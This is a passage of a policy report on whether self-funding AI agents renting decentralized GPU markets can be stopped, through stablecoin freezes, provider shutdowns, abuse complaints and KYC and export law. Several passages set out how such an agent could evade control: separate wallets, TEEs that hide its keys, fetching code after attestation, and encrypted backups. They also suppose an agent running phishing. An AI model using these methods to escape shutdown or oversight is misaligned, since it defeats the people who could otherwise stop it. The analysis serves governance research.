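The address where an agent keeps its USDC is harder to find if the victim never paid the agent. Suppose an agent on Akash runs a phishing site. An investigator can trace the site to its provider and then to the lease, which shows the renter's wallet on Akash's chain. That wallet contains AKT, so the investigator has to trace it back through an exchange or a pool to find the USDC address. An exchange may answer a court order. For a swap in a pool, the investigator can read the record on the blockchain, but may have to match it with a transfer on another chain.

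By the time a wallet is frozen, the provider could have shut the site down. For a single machine, asking the owner to shut it down is usually quicker than going after the money. A freeze is more useful when one wallet pays for many copies of an agent on different providers' machines, because it cuts off new funding for all of them at once. If each copy has its own wallet, investigators have to find every wallet.

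Labels can also be wrong. EMM Legal notes that Tether's monitoring can flag an address for being close to illicit money, which doesn't prove that its owner did anything wrong. Daodu describes how someone who accepts stolen coins in an ordinary private trade can end up with a frozen wallet. An honest agent with hundreds of small customers would face this risk because it can't easily check where each of them got their money.

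### Cards, stablecoins and the networks' own tokens

Cards give outsiders the most control. The card issuer approves or declines each charge within seconds and can cancel the card. A customer who gets nothing in return can dispute the charge. An agent that pays for Dispersed with somebody's card can lose access to new computing time as soon as that person calls the bank. To accept cards from its own customers, the agent would normally need a merchant account in the name of a person or company.

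Stablecoins have no such dispute process. Wu points out that an agent can't undo a payment on a blockchain, even one made by mistake. A customer who paid a fraudulent agent can't simply ask Circle for a refund, and would probably need the police or a court to get the coins frozen first.

AKT is harder to freeze than either, because no company has a blacklist for it. Token holders would have to vote in public for software that blocked an address, which would give the agent time to move its tokens.

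IO and RENDER are on Solana, where a token's creator can either keep the power to freeze it or give that power up permanently. The setting is public. Whoever creates the upcoming Solana version of AKT will have the same choice. A token can therefore be freezable even if it belongs to a decentralized network.

Even a coin with no issuer, such as ether, can sometimes be frozen. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, and its Security Council can make emergency changes to the network's software. After the Binance theft, the council froze 8,425 ether on Arbitrum, worth about $19 million. It can't freeze ether on Ethereum itself.

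Tokens that are hard to freeze can also lose value quickly, and language models' choices seem to reflect this tradeoff. In an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which Wu cites, 36 models made open-ended choices about money in 9,000 scenarios. They chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79% of the time. If agents behave this way in practice, Circle could freeze their spending money but not most of their savings. However, the institute promotes Bitcoin, and answers to hypothetical questions may not predict what an agent would do with money it needs to rent compute.

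### What a freeze does to a running agent

If Circle freezes an agent's USDC just after the agent has paid for a week on an A100, the agent loses its savings but can use that week to earn money in a new wallet.

Whether a freeze stops an agent depends on the agent's finances. Suppose an agent costs $25 a day to run and has saved $750 to last until its monthly payday. If Circle freezes that money, the agent will probably run out of server time before more arrives, unless a sponsor steps in. A freeze would have little effect on a rich agent with money in several tokens. Freezes therefore work best on agents that are barely breaking even, which on the available evidence is probably most of them.

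Those agents are also the least likely to have their funds frozen. The five Tron addresses that Tether froze in January held an average of $36 million each, while an agent with its own A100 spends about $1,090 a month. Freezing an address would take little effort, but an investigator might spend days tracing it and preparing a warrant. Police have little reason to do that for $750 unless the agent has caused serious harm or many similar agents are operating.

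### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

Freezing coins is legally simpler than banning the software that handles them. The main US test of this was Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools users' deposits so outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. OFAC put it on the sanctions list on 8 August 2022, saying people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Circle froze about 75,000 USDC at the listed addresses that day. The contracts kept running, and anyone willing to break the sanctions could still use them with ether.

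Six Tornado Cash users sued to overturn the sanctions. OFAC had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts weren't property because nobody could own them. The developers had permanently given up control of the contracts in 2020, and since then nobody had been able to alter them or stop others from using them. The court left it to Congress to decide whether to extend the law to such software. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

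The ruling doesn't protect the people who write such software from prosecution. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

A self-funding agent would get little protection from *Van Loon*. Somebody owns its server and can turn it off. Its coins are also much more like ordinary property than the Tornado Cash contracts are, because whoever has the key can spend them and keep everyone else from doing so. The ruling might matter more for a marketplace made entirely of unchangeable contracts, like the pure design Xu describes. Akash isn't one, since its token holders can vote to replace its software.

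OFAC could also have trouble showing that a foreign person or country has an interest in an agent's money. This may be impossible if nobody knows who launched the agent.

Prosecutors can also pursue the money without finding its owner. In a civil forfeiture case, the US government sues the property itself and argues that it is connected to a crime. In 2020 it brought *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts* over money it linked to North Korean hackers. Qu and colleagues suggest a similar approach to agents, in which an agent's funds could be frozen or seized, and people who materially enable its deployment or benefit from it would remain liable too.

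In a forfeiture case, anyone who claims the property can contest the seizure in court. An agent can't do this for itself, and an anonymous developer who wanted the money back would have to identify themselves.

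## What can the owners of the machines and datacenters do?

The owner of a machine can stop an agent by switching the machine off, without a court order and without knowing whose agent it is. A TEE doesn't prevent this, though it can keep the owner from reading the agent's secrets. The datacenter that houses the machine and the carrier that connects it can also cut it off. But owners may not know that an agent is there, and they have little reason to look until someone complains.

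### Who owns Akash's hardware

Akash has about 60 active providers. Akash Network's *Monetize Your Compute Infrastructure*, a live page for prospective providers, lists 62, and an older capacity page from Akash Network listed 73. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* gives quarterly averages from the research firm Messari, and indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* reports a count from Akash's public API. DEXTools' *What Is Akash Network?* (2026) gives 200 to 300, far more than any count from the network itself.

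| Period | Active providers | GPUs on offer | GPUs in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, older | 73 | 645 | 427 | Akash Network |
| October to December 2025, average | 63 | About 786 | About 197 | TokenPost |
| January to March 2026, average | 58 | 334 | 84 | TokenPost |
| About 23 June 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | indiebuidl |
| Undated live page | 62 | 452 | Not given | Akash Network |

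TokenPost also reports GPU utilization of 33.7% for early 2026, but 84 GPUs in use out of 334 is 25%. The higher figure apparently comes from dividing the GPUs in use by the idle ones.

The hardware is clearly concentrated, although these counters don't show the largest provider's share. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Akash's average number of providers fell by five, and it lost about 450 GPUs. Either some of the departing providers were very large, or a few of the remaining ones withdrew many machines.

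The likely cause is the end of a subsidy. Akash's token holders control a community pool, which pays for GPUs under a program run by Overclock Labs. According to Akash Network's *Prop 303*, the program's second round covered 808 GPUs, more than half of them H100s, at a committed cost of about $10.3 million. That is roughly twice the $5 million that customers had spent on the network in total by early 2026, according to Javed (2026), *Q1 2026 Report*. In Akash Network's *Prop 315*, Overclock Labs warned that contracts were about to expire and that the GPUs would leave the network without new money. It asked for enough to keep 120 of them for another year: 64 H200s, 32 A100s and 24 H100s.

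Those 120 GPUs seem to have done most of the network's GPU work. Akash Network's *Prop 329* (2026) gives their average utilization in February as 59%, or about 71 GPUs, while renters used an average of 84 across all of Akash that quarter. The proposal also reports revenue of $2,297 a day in February, apparently for the subsidized GPUs alone, compared with about $2,800 a day for the whole network, based on TokenPost's quarterly total. The program's share was a little over 80% on either measure.

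The owners of these GPUs are probably easy to identify. Akash Network's *Provider Incentives Pilot (PIP)* describes the intended suppliers as professional operators, usually with datacenters of tier 2 or higher, which have some backup power and cooling. A standard server holds eight H100s, so 120 GPUs would fill only 15 servers. Two or three companies could own them all.

This also gives Overclock Labs more influence than the blockchain's rules give it. It arranges the contracts with these datacenters and collects the revenue from their leases. It proposed to keep 10% of the revenue from ordinary rentals and 30% from reservations. These datacenters would probably agree if Overclock Labs asked them to remove a renter.

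### io.net's false GPUs

Advertised GPU counts can refer to listed GPUs, which somebody has registered, verified GPUs, which have passed a test by the network, or rented GPUs, which are doing paid work. An agent needs a GPU that is real, idle and affordable, and there may be far fewer of those than advertised.

io.net's press release for Agent Cloud in March 2026 advertised more than 10,000 GPUs, and a later account gave about 30,000. Own Your Mind, an anonymous website, gives 327,000 "verified" GPUs, the same inflated total that Wu compared with the far fewer active devices.

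The gap was even wider in April 2024, when io.net was about to launch its IO token and people expected free tokens for supplying hardware. Some of them faked GPUs to increase their share, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. They used virtual GPUs and exploited a leak of user IDs to make nonexistent machines appear on io.net's public list. Ahmad Shadid, then io.net's chief executive, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, as reported in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

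Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive convicted of fraud, had publicly questioned io.net's numbers. On 27 April, he tried to find out how many GPUs io.net had and got four answers, which Chainspot reproduced. The table combines these answers with Shadid's figures.

| GPUs | How someone arrived at the number |
|---|---|
| 564,306 | io.net's headline figure, according to Shkreli |
| 120,000 | Passed io.net's first round of tests |
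| 69,415 | Another figure Shkreli found, which never changed |
| About 12,000 | Real and active, according to Shadid's final count |
| 11,107 | Shkreli's count by hand from io.net's public list |
| 7,648 | Available when Shkreli tried to rent |

Shkreli's hand count was within about 10% of the number io.net eventually settled on, although an io.net executive suggested that he had a personal motive, and The Block mentions a claim that he was planning a competing product. io.net's first tests were much less accurate, since up to nine in ten of the GPUs that passed may have been fake.

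io.net now makes every device solve a set of tasks before anyone can rent it. After the attack it also announced identity checks for enterprise suppliers and a deposit of IO tokens that a supplier would lose for cheating. It had an obvious financial reason to find out who its suppliers were, because it was paying them.

A real GPU can be unavailable too. Nanos and colleagues tried and failed to rent a GPU on Akash, where they saw a "supposed 64 active providers". SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) dates those tests to August and September 2025, when Overclock Labs' program was still paying for hundreds of H100s.

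Finding the owner of a machine on io.net can take several steps. Solana Compass' *io.net* lists datacenters, crypto miners and other networks as io.net's sources of hardware. If a GPU comes from another network, io.net may have records only of that network, which in turn has records of the provider. The provider may itself be renting the machine. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard that some renters were dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

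Suppliers can also leave for reasons unrelated to the renter. io.net's *Tokenomics Litepaper* describes the risk of a "negative spiral", in which the token's price falls, suppliers leave, and the smaller network attracts fewer customers. An agent renting from one of those suppliers would lose its machine.

### Home computers

Home users appear to supply a small part of Akash's capacity. TokenPost writes that Akash's providers have historically been mostly datacenter operators. On 25 February 2026, Akash opened early access to Homenode, its program for people with gaming GPUs, and Javed said it was still in testing after the first quarter. Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices* presents the program as a way to contribute a single powerful machine without specialized expertise. There is no public count of participants.

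Render has added consumer machines through Salad, a company that pays people to use their gaming PCs when they're idle. Dispersed's operator terms require Salad to get the Render Network Foundation's approval for this. The PC's owner uses Salad's app and may not know about Render. The owner can close the app to play a game, and Salad can presumably stop sending work to that PC. An agent running there could lose its machine several times a day, so consumer PCs are better for short jobs than for hosting an agent's only copy.

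Javed argues that home computers make Akash more resilient, because machines in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running if an attack destroyed a datacenter in the Middle East. That is true of the network, but an agent whose only copy was in the destroyed datacenter would still stop running. However, anyone in the house can unplug a home computer, and many home internet contracts restrict running servers.

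### Who a provider depends on

A provider that owns its servers often keeps them in a colocation site, a datacenter that rents out space, power and network connections for other people's machines. A provider without its own hardware can rent a server from a cloud company and offer it on a marketplace, if both allow it. The colocation site or cloud company is the provider's upstream host.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they can cut off |
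|---|---|---|
| Provider | The renter's wallet or account, the image and the traffic | One container |
| Cloud company that rents out the server | The provider's account and the server's traffic | The whole server |
| Colocation site | The provider's name and power use | All of the provider's machines at that site |
| Internet carrier | The customer and the volume and destinations of traffic | The connection |
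| Electricity supplier | The building's power use | The building |

Stopping an agent at the datacenter affects more unrelated renters than stopping it at the provider. In early 2026 Akash had an average of 583 active leases across 58 providers, or about ten each. A colocation site that disconnected an average provider to stop one agent would interrupt about nine other leases, so it would probably ask the provider to deal with the agent first.

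Even very large GPU companies depend on datacenters owned by others. Wu's article for Cambridge Judge Business School describes how crypto-mining companies have become landlords to the AI industry because they already had power, cooling and grid access. Core Scientific, for example, signed hosting contracts worth over $10 billion with CoreWeave, a GPU cloud.

An investigator can usually find a provider's upstream host from public records. Akash Network's API lists each provider's web address, GPU models and current GPU usage. The web address resolves to an IP address, and public registries show which company holds it. The provider's own entry may be less helpful, since the email and website fields are both empty in a sample from Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*.

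### What upstream hosts forbid

Hosting companies set acceptable-use rules for their customers. AWS forbids fraud, attacks on other systems and unsolicited mass email, among other things, and may disable whatever breaks the rules. If a provider rents its server from AWS, the provider is the customer and is responsible for what its renters do. AWS can suspend the provider's account even if the provider didn't know what the renter was running.

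A host can also ban a type of software that harms nobody. Hetzner, a large German hosting company, said in August 2022 that its terms banned running blockchain nodes as well as mining. On 2 November 2022 it blocked servers that were running Solana's validator software. About 1,000 validators went offline, and together they held more than a fifth of the tokens staked on Solana.

Solana kept working because the missing validators held less than a third of the stake, but the affected operators had to find other hosts. One company was able to shut down many machines within hours without stopping the network. An agent running on one of those machines would have gone offline too, even if it had done nothing wrong.

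A provider that runs Akash's software on a Hetzner server is using the server to take part in a blockchain network, which Hetzner might regard as a breach of its rule. The provider's renters would have no warning, because they can see the provider's web address and hardware but not its contract with Hetzner.

### What a provider can see

Akash Network's *Confidential Compute* states that in a standard deployment, the provider's operating system has full access to a container's memory. A dishonest provider could copy an agent's wallet key from memory and take its money. Even an honest provider could read the agent's instructions and find out what it was doing.

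Few providers are likely to go to this trouble. Akash's founder, Osuri, writes in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that renters used to rely on a provider's reputation, security audits and the assumption that operators had neither the time nor the incentive to inspect individual containers. Osuri considers that good enough for a game server but not for medical records. An agent with $750 in its wallet needs a level of protection somewhere between the two.

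Providers can collect some information without effort. On Akash, the provider receives a manifest that lists the image's name and the ports through which the container accepts connections. Its network equipment shows how much data the container sends and where it goes, though encryption hides the content of most web traffic. The provider can easily notice a container that opens connections to thousands of mail servers, but one that sends a question to a model company every few minutes looks like many ordinary apps.

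Owners can learn even less from power use. A data-center GPU that is running a model draws several hundred watts, much more than an idle one, so the owner can tell that it's busy. But a self-funding agent and a company's customer service chatbot could use the same model and draw the same power.

A provider may be able to tell from the image that a program is an agent. Since 26 March 2026, the Akash Agents service has let people start OpenClaw or Hermes, two popular open-source agents, with one click. TokenPost reports that the daily number of new leases grew faster afterwards. A provider that sees the OpenClaw image can be fairly sure that it's hosting an agent, but it still can't tell whether someone is using the agent to sort email or the agent is paying its own rent with nobody in charge.

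Akash Network's *Operations* lists blocking specific container images among a provider's routine tasks, but Akash's tools for this are unfinished. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposed a shared database of known offensive applications, sorted by region, that each provider could adapt to its own policies, with the stated aim of protecting providers' brands. The proposal was still a draft when last updated in July 2025, and completion was expected by 31 December 2026.

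### What a TEE hides

Akash's experimental TEE feature runs the container inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The provider's administrators can still see that the virtual machine exists and how many resources it uses. The encryption slows the program by about 1 to 5%, and GPU protection may add to this.

An agent shouldn't just take the provider's word that a TEE is genuine. It can check by a process called attestation:

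1. The agent, or another copy of it, sends the machine a random number 64 bytes long.
2. The processor puts this number in a report on what it is running and signs the report with a key built into the hardware.
3. The agent checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer, which is AMD or Intel for the processor and Nvidia for the GPU.

The random number proves that the report is new, so the provider can't reuse an old one from another machine. An agent could wait for a valid report before it sends its wallet key to the new container.

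A TEE on Akash doesn't hide what's in the container image, because the image has to come from a public registry, where the provider can also download and examine it. An agent can get around this by starting from a general-purpose image and fetching its real code once it's inside the TEE. Akash's own example similarly has the container download a model after it starts.

Most home computers can't offer this protection. According to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support*, a provider needs a recent AMD EPYC or Intel Xeon processor, and these are server chips. An agent that requires a TEE will mostly run on professional hardware, whose owner is likely to be a business with a host, a carrier and a reputation.

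The protection also depends on who has physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses TEE.fail, an attack in which someone attaches a device to the server's memory modules and records the data passing through. The equipment costs about $1,000 and the attack takes about 15 minutes. The attack can expose the keys that sign attestation reports, which an attacker could use to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

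Google's datacenters use armed guards and biometric locks to keep strangers away from the servers, but on Akash an agent may most need protection from the server's owner, who can open the case at any time. An agent also has no general way to check what kind of building its server is in. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for Ethereum, notes that Microsoft and Google provide some evidence that a TEE is running in their clouds, but that these methods don't work on bare-metal servers, which customers use directly without a cloud company's virtual machine. A TEE therefore protects an agent reasonably well against a curious provider, but much less against a determined one.

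### Switching off a protected agent

Hu and Fangting argue that running agents in TEEs spreads responsibility among model companies, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the TEE or stop the agent. They leave out the server's owner, who can stop even an encrypted program by turning off the server.

Akash's marketing has the same tension. Its page for prospective providers advertises a global network with "No Off Switch" and promises them "complete operational sovereignty" over their own machines. Both can be true, because providers can switch off their own machines even though no single switch turns off the whole network.

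A provider that wants to remove a protected agent can close its lease, after which the provider's software should remove the agent's container. Akash Network advises providers to check that this has happened, because a container sometimes keeps running after its lease has closed. The provider can also shut down the virtual machine or turn off the server. Another option is to block the container's internet connection, which leaves the agent running but unable to reach customers, pay for anything or send requests to a model company.

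Running in a TEE can make a shutdown more damaging. On Akash, a protected container's files are kept in the virtual machine's memory rather than on a disk, so they disappear when it stops. If an agent generates its wallet key inside the TEE and never makes a copy, the provider can't steal the agent's money, but switching off the machine destroys the key and nobody can ever spend the money.

An agent can avoid this by keeping an encrypted backup elsewhere, but it then depends on whoever stores the backup. It also needs a way to recover the backup's key without the machine it has just lost.

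Hu and Fangting expect agents that nobody can destroy to be controlled at the edges of the network through what they call quarantine, in which websites delist the agents, stablecoin issuers freeze their money and data services refuse to deal with them. The owner of a server that an agent rents can do something much simpler and turn the server off.

### Would an owner act?

A provider usually loses little by removing one renter. In the first quarter of 2026, Akash's leases brought in $253,250 and renters opened 43,540 new ones, so the average new lease was worth less than $6. An agent that rents an A100 around the clock pays much more, about $36 a day, but the provider may be able to replace it quickly. The GPUs in Overclock Labs' program were 72% busy in May 2026, and the company projected 85% for June.

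Some datacenters may lose no income when they remove an agent. The budget in Prop 315 pays for each A100 at $0.82 an hour for a full year, whether or not anyone is renting it. If the datacenter's contract works the same way, it still gets the same payment after the removal, and the community pool loses the rent.

Looking for bad renters takes time and brings in no money. Akash presents the lack of contact with customers as an advantage, because providers don't need salespeople or invoices. A provider with hundreds of short leases may not look at any of them unless something breaks or somebody complains.

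People normally report internet abuse to the owner of the network it came from. Suppose an agent on Akash sends fraudulent emails. A recipient, or more likely a security company, traces the sending IP address to a datacenter or carrier. That company forwards the complaint to its customer, the provider, which has to work out which container sent the emails. If several containers share an IP address, the provider needs the exact time the emails were sent and its own traffic records. It can then close that container's lease.

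The complaint can succeed without anyone identifying the agent's owner or contacting Akash. The provider acts because its host could otherwise disconnect all of the provider's machines. Hosts' legal duties vary by country, but a host may act just to keep its IP addresses off the blocklists that email companies use.

Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026) note that many hosting companies act quickly on reports of abuse, but some don't. Working with Dutch law enforcement, they got access to the internal systems of one host with a reputation for abuse to study which complaints it acted on and why. If both a provider and its datacenter ignore complaints, the next company to ask is the carrier that connects the datacenter.

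There is very little public information on how providers on Akash, io.net or Render have handled complaints. Akash's records of closed leases include reason codes, but none of the codes stands for abuse, so the records don't show which leases were closed because of it.

Complaints also work only against agents that bother someone. Victims of a phishing site can report it, since its address is in every phishing message. An agent that trades crypto or writes product descriptions gives nobody a reason to complain to its provider, which may keep renting to it as long as it pays.

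## What must sellers of compute know about their customers?

As of early December 2026, neither US nor EU law generally requires people who rent out GPUs to identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024, which would have covered even a single small server, but apparently never finalized it. The rules in force cover particular customers, such as people under sanctions, or take effect only after a complaint. India has required identity checks since 2022.

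### The US proposal for cloud customers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS was worried about foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and then quickly moved to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers that might not record their customers' identities.

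The proposal covered any service that provides processing, storage or networking and lets customers run software they choose. It included free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines. Rentals on Akash, io.net and Dispersed would fit this definition. Render's original rendering jobs probably wouldn't, because the artist doesn't supply the program.

Each American provider would have needed a written program for identifying its customers. It would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. It would also have had to verify foreign customers well enough to form a reasonable belief about their true identity, the standard US banks already have to meet. Providers could have chosen their own verification methods, and BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be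 too much work.

If an agent had asked an American provider for a $5 server under this rule, the provider would have needed the name of whoever was behind the agent, because a customer had to be a person or an organization. If nobody was behind it, the provider couldn't have verified the customer. Its program would have had to set out what the provider would do next, such as refusing the account or monitoring it while it kept trying to verify the customer. If an American had opened the account and handed it to the agent, the provider would have recorded that person's details without having to verify them. BIS asked whether those details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

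American resellers counted as providers. American providers also had to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks, which would have addressed the problem of marketplaces having only the reseller's name. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies were exempt.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have been issued since then. Part of the proposal has also lost its legal basis, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the second of the two presidential orders it rested on. That order had extended the checks to foreign resellers and required reports on foreign customers training large AI models. The first order, from January 2021, apparently still stands, so the Commerce Department could finish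 the rest.

### Sanctions

US sanctions law applies to every American provider, however small. It forbids most dealings with people on the sanctions list and with certain countries, and the Treasury can fine a provider that did not know who its customer was. A provider earns about $36 a day from an A100, while the maximum civil penalty in 2025 was more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher.

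The law doesn't generally tell providers how to identify customers, but OFAC takes their precautions into account when it sets a penalty. In December 2020, BitGo, an American crypto wallet company, agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions by users in places such as Iran and Crimea. It had recorded their IP addresses for security but hadn't used them to check where the users were. io.net also records IP addresses, so it would be in a weak position if it ignored them.

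An Akash provider can check a renter's wallet address against OFAC's list for free, but a new wallet won't be on it. Whether the law allows renting to an agent depends on who has an interest in it. If the North Korean government launched an agent to raise money, an American provider couldn't lawfully rent to it, even if the agent only wrote harmless product descriptions.

The money-laundering laws that require banks to check customers' identities probably don't cover providers. Allen and colleagues note that FinCEN's 2013 guidance treats people who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it, such as miners who spend what they have mined. A provider that accepts AKT for running a container looks more like a user than an exchanger or administrator.

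### Remote access to controlled chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

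A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a license if they know that a data center will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

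"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or about 5,000. An H100's is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s.

Even if all 334 of Akash's GPUs in early 2026 had been H100s in one building, all rented by Chinese companies, the total would have been about 5.3 million. An agent with one GPU can't reach the threshold by itself, but its GPU could count toward the total of a large data center with many Chinese customers.

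The total also includes linked data centers, which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Akash's independent providers probably don't count as linked, since each lease runs on one provider's machines, but a network that combines machines in several places into one cluster might.

Large data centers must investigate their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes direct and indirect ownership. Under US export rules, officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to find out, so ignorance isn't a safe defense. The rule also covers chips already bought if their owner later starts using them to serve these companies. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get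 a license.

The rule still works by controlling the chip, but the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let BIS control remote access itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick (2025) had introduced a Senate version with Ron Wyden the month before. The campaign group FDD Action was still urging its passage in June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have become law since. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

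### European and Indian rules

In the EU, a host's main duties begin when somebody complains. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires every hosting company to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. Article 6 protects hosts from liability for illegal material they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they learn of it. Under Article 16, a notice gives a host that knowledge if a careful host could tell from it, without a detailed legal analysis, that the material was illegal.

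If an agent runs a phishing site on a German provider's server, a bank's notice with the site's address and a copy of the fake login page is probably enough to establish that the provider knows about the site. If the provider ignores the notice, it loses its protection from liability, and national law determines whether it has to compensate the victims. A notice that a container holds an agent with no owner wouldn't remove that protection, because running such an agent isn't illegal in itself.

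The act doesn't require hosts to identify their customers, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor them. Authorities can order a host to hand over information about a customer, but only information it has already collected to provide its service. If the customer signed up with only a crypto wallet, that may be little more than a wallet address and some connection records.

Hosts must also publish contact details. An Akash provider in the EU that leaves its email and website fields blank, as in the sample entry from Akash's guide, would need to publish contact details elsewhere.

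US law is more lenient toward hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects them from civil claims over what their customers publish, even after they receive a complaint, though it has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property.

The EU's AI Act mostly puts duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or have them developed and bring them to market, and on "deployers", who use AI systems under their own authority. Someone who only rents out a machine is neither. Akash's one-click service for starting OpenClaw is a less clear case, because a company that makes an AI system available to others can be a distributor, though the act exempts much open-source software. If an agent's developer has disappeared and nobody is using the agent, it may have no deployer.

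India requires data centers, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to identify their customers. Under directions that its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued in April 2022, they must record customers' validated names, addresses, contact numbers and reasons for renting, and keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. An Indian provider that knows its renter only by an Akash wallet address could hardly comply.

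### Which seller has the duty?

These rules assume that a customer buys from an identifiable seller. On a decentralized marketplace, the seller could be the individual provider, the company behind the interface, or the foundation or token holders behind the network.

| Rule | Individual provider | Company behind the interface | Foundation or token holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US identification proposal, not in force | Yes, if American | Yes for io.net and probably for the managed Console | A foreign foundation only as a reseller; token holders unclear |
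| US sanctions | Yes, if American | Yes, if American | A foreign foundation if it causes an American to break them; token holders unclear |
| US remote-access rule | Only with hundreds of advanced chips | If it supplies or controls that many | Unlikely |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if it serves EU customers | Probably, if it hosts the program or controls the account | Possibly for Render's foundation; token holders unclear |
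| EU AI Act | Not for renting out a machine | Not unless it also supplies the AI system | Not for running a marketplace |

The proposed US rule had no general exemption for small providers. An American offering one gaming GPU on Akash Homenode could therefore have needed a written customer identification program, as Amazon would have.

The proposal would have been hard to apply to Console Air. Console Air helps renters send their own orders but doesn't own machines or buy computing time for resale, so a person who hosts a copy of it probably isn't selling compute. If the provider were also outside the United States, it's unclear whether anyone involved in the rental would have had to identify the renter.

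Dispersed has a similar problem, because Render's foundation is in the Cayman Islands while some of its operators may be American. Under the proposal, an American operator would have been responsible for the identification program even though the foundation signs up the users. The foundation's contract already includes KYC terms, so the operator might have been able to rely on the foundation's checks.

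The law can sometimes reach token holders. In June 2023, a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a group of token holders that ran a trading service by voting. The court treated the group as an association that could be sued and imposed a penalty of $643,542. Akash's token holders also vote on how the network runs, but providers host the containers, and a court would find it much easier to pursue them. Allen and colleagues write that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only", in which case the authorities can go after the company that actually runs the project.

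### Identity checks for large purchases

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for KYC for compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. This would give the government early warning of dangerous advances and help close the rental loophole in export controls. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it over time, so that it covered frontier developers but affected other customers as little as possible.

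President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and colleagues suggested that cloud companies should also keep records, verify what large customers were doing and sometimes enforce the rules.

None of this would catch an agent that rents one GPU. An A100 running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second would need about 10,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the agent only runs a finished model, its work wouldn't count toward the threshold at all, because the threshold applies only to training.

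A spending threshold would have to be below about $1,090 a month to include an agent with its own A100, and below about $5 a month to include one on a small server. At those levels, it would also cover students, hobbyists and small businesses. A size threshold works for frontier training because few customers buy that much computing power, but self-funding agents buy the same small amounts as those customers.

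The threshold also works only if somebody adds up the purchases. If 100 copies of an agent each rent one GPU from a different provider, no provider sees a large customer. Akash's public ledger would show the total if all the copies paid from the same wallet, but providers have no duty to check it.

The 2024 proposal could have covered small agents because its identification rules were meant to stop hackers, who can do a lot of damage from a cheap server. It treated large training runs separately. A government that wanted to know who was behind self-funding agents would therefore need a rule more like the one against hackers. Such a rule would affect far more people than Egan and Heim's scheme.

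### The case for not asking

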